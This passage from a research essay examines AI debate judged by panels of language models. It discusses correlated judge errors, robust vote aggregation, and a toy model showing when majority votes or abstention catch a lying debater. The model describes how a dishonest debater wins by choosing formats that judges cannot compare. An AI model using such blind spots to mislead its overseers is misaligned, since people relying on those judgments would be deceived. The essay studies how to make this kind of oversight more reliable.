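Letting judges argue with one another adds little if one of them is already strong. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with a much better judge, GLM-5.1. The pair reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, about the same as the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 reached alone. The pair's figure is uncertain because the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't parse a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened.

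Judges who often disagree may still make correlated errors. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, yet it gave 71.7% of debates to the side opposing the motion, although the topics were meant to be balanced. Nobody had established which side deserved to win, so the imbalance could reflect a shared bias or a real difference in the debates.

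Better ways of combining votes can protect a panel from a few bad members. *RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty judge can distort an ordinary average of scores without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates failures in up to half the panel. But the method can't protect against a blind spot that most members share.

These results support Voudouris's warning about shared errors, at least for AI panels. They don't rule out his proposal, because he has juries of people in mind. Voting did improve people's accuracy in the study of prior beliefs, though the debaters in that study weren't trained to exploit them.

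### When would a panel help?

In the price-format model, a panel helps most if its members fail to compare different pairs of formats. Suppose debaters can write in four formats: numbered steps, prose, technical vocabulary, and questions with answers. Each of three judges can compare every pair except two:

| | Can't compare |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Steps with prose, technical with questions |
| Judge 2 | Steps with technical, prose with questions |
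| Judge 3 | Steps with questions, prose with technical |

Each judge alone is right 87.5% of the time if both debaters choose their formats optimally. A majority vote of the judges is always right, because at most one of them can't compare any given pair. Three copies of judge 1, however, would all be unable to compare the same pairs. If each copy tossed its own coin on those pairs, the panel would still be right 87.5% of the time. If each copy instead picked the truth only 40% of the time on those pairs, one copy would be right 85% of the time overall and the panel of three about 84%.

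More generally, the honest debater always wins if it has a format that most of the panel can compare with any given alternative. Different judges can make up the majority for different alternatives, so the format can be universally comparable for the panel even if no single judge can compare it with all the others.

Yang and colleagues' correlations can't show whether real judges complement one another in this way, because they average over questions instead of separating pairs of formats. Two judges with a low average correlation might still both fail on the pair of formats that a liar would choose, and a high average correlation doesn't rule out that they differ on that pair. An experimenter would have to measure each judge's comparison probabilities for the same pairs of formats.

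A panel could do better still if its members knew when they couldn't compare. Suppose three judges each manage a comparison half the time, independently. If those who can't compare toss coins, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they abstain instead, and the panel tosses a coin only when all three abstain, it is right 94% of the time. UK AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. That depends on whether confident raters are more likely to have managed the comparison, and in the detective debates the most confident judges were right less than half the time.
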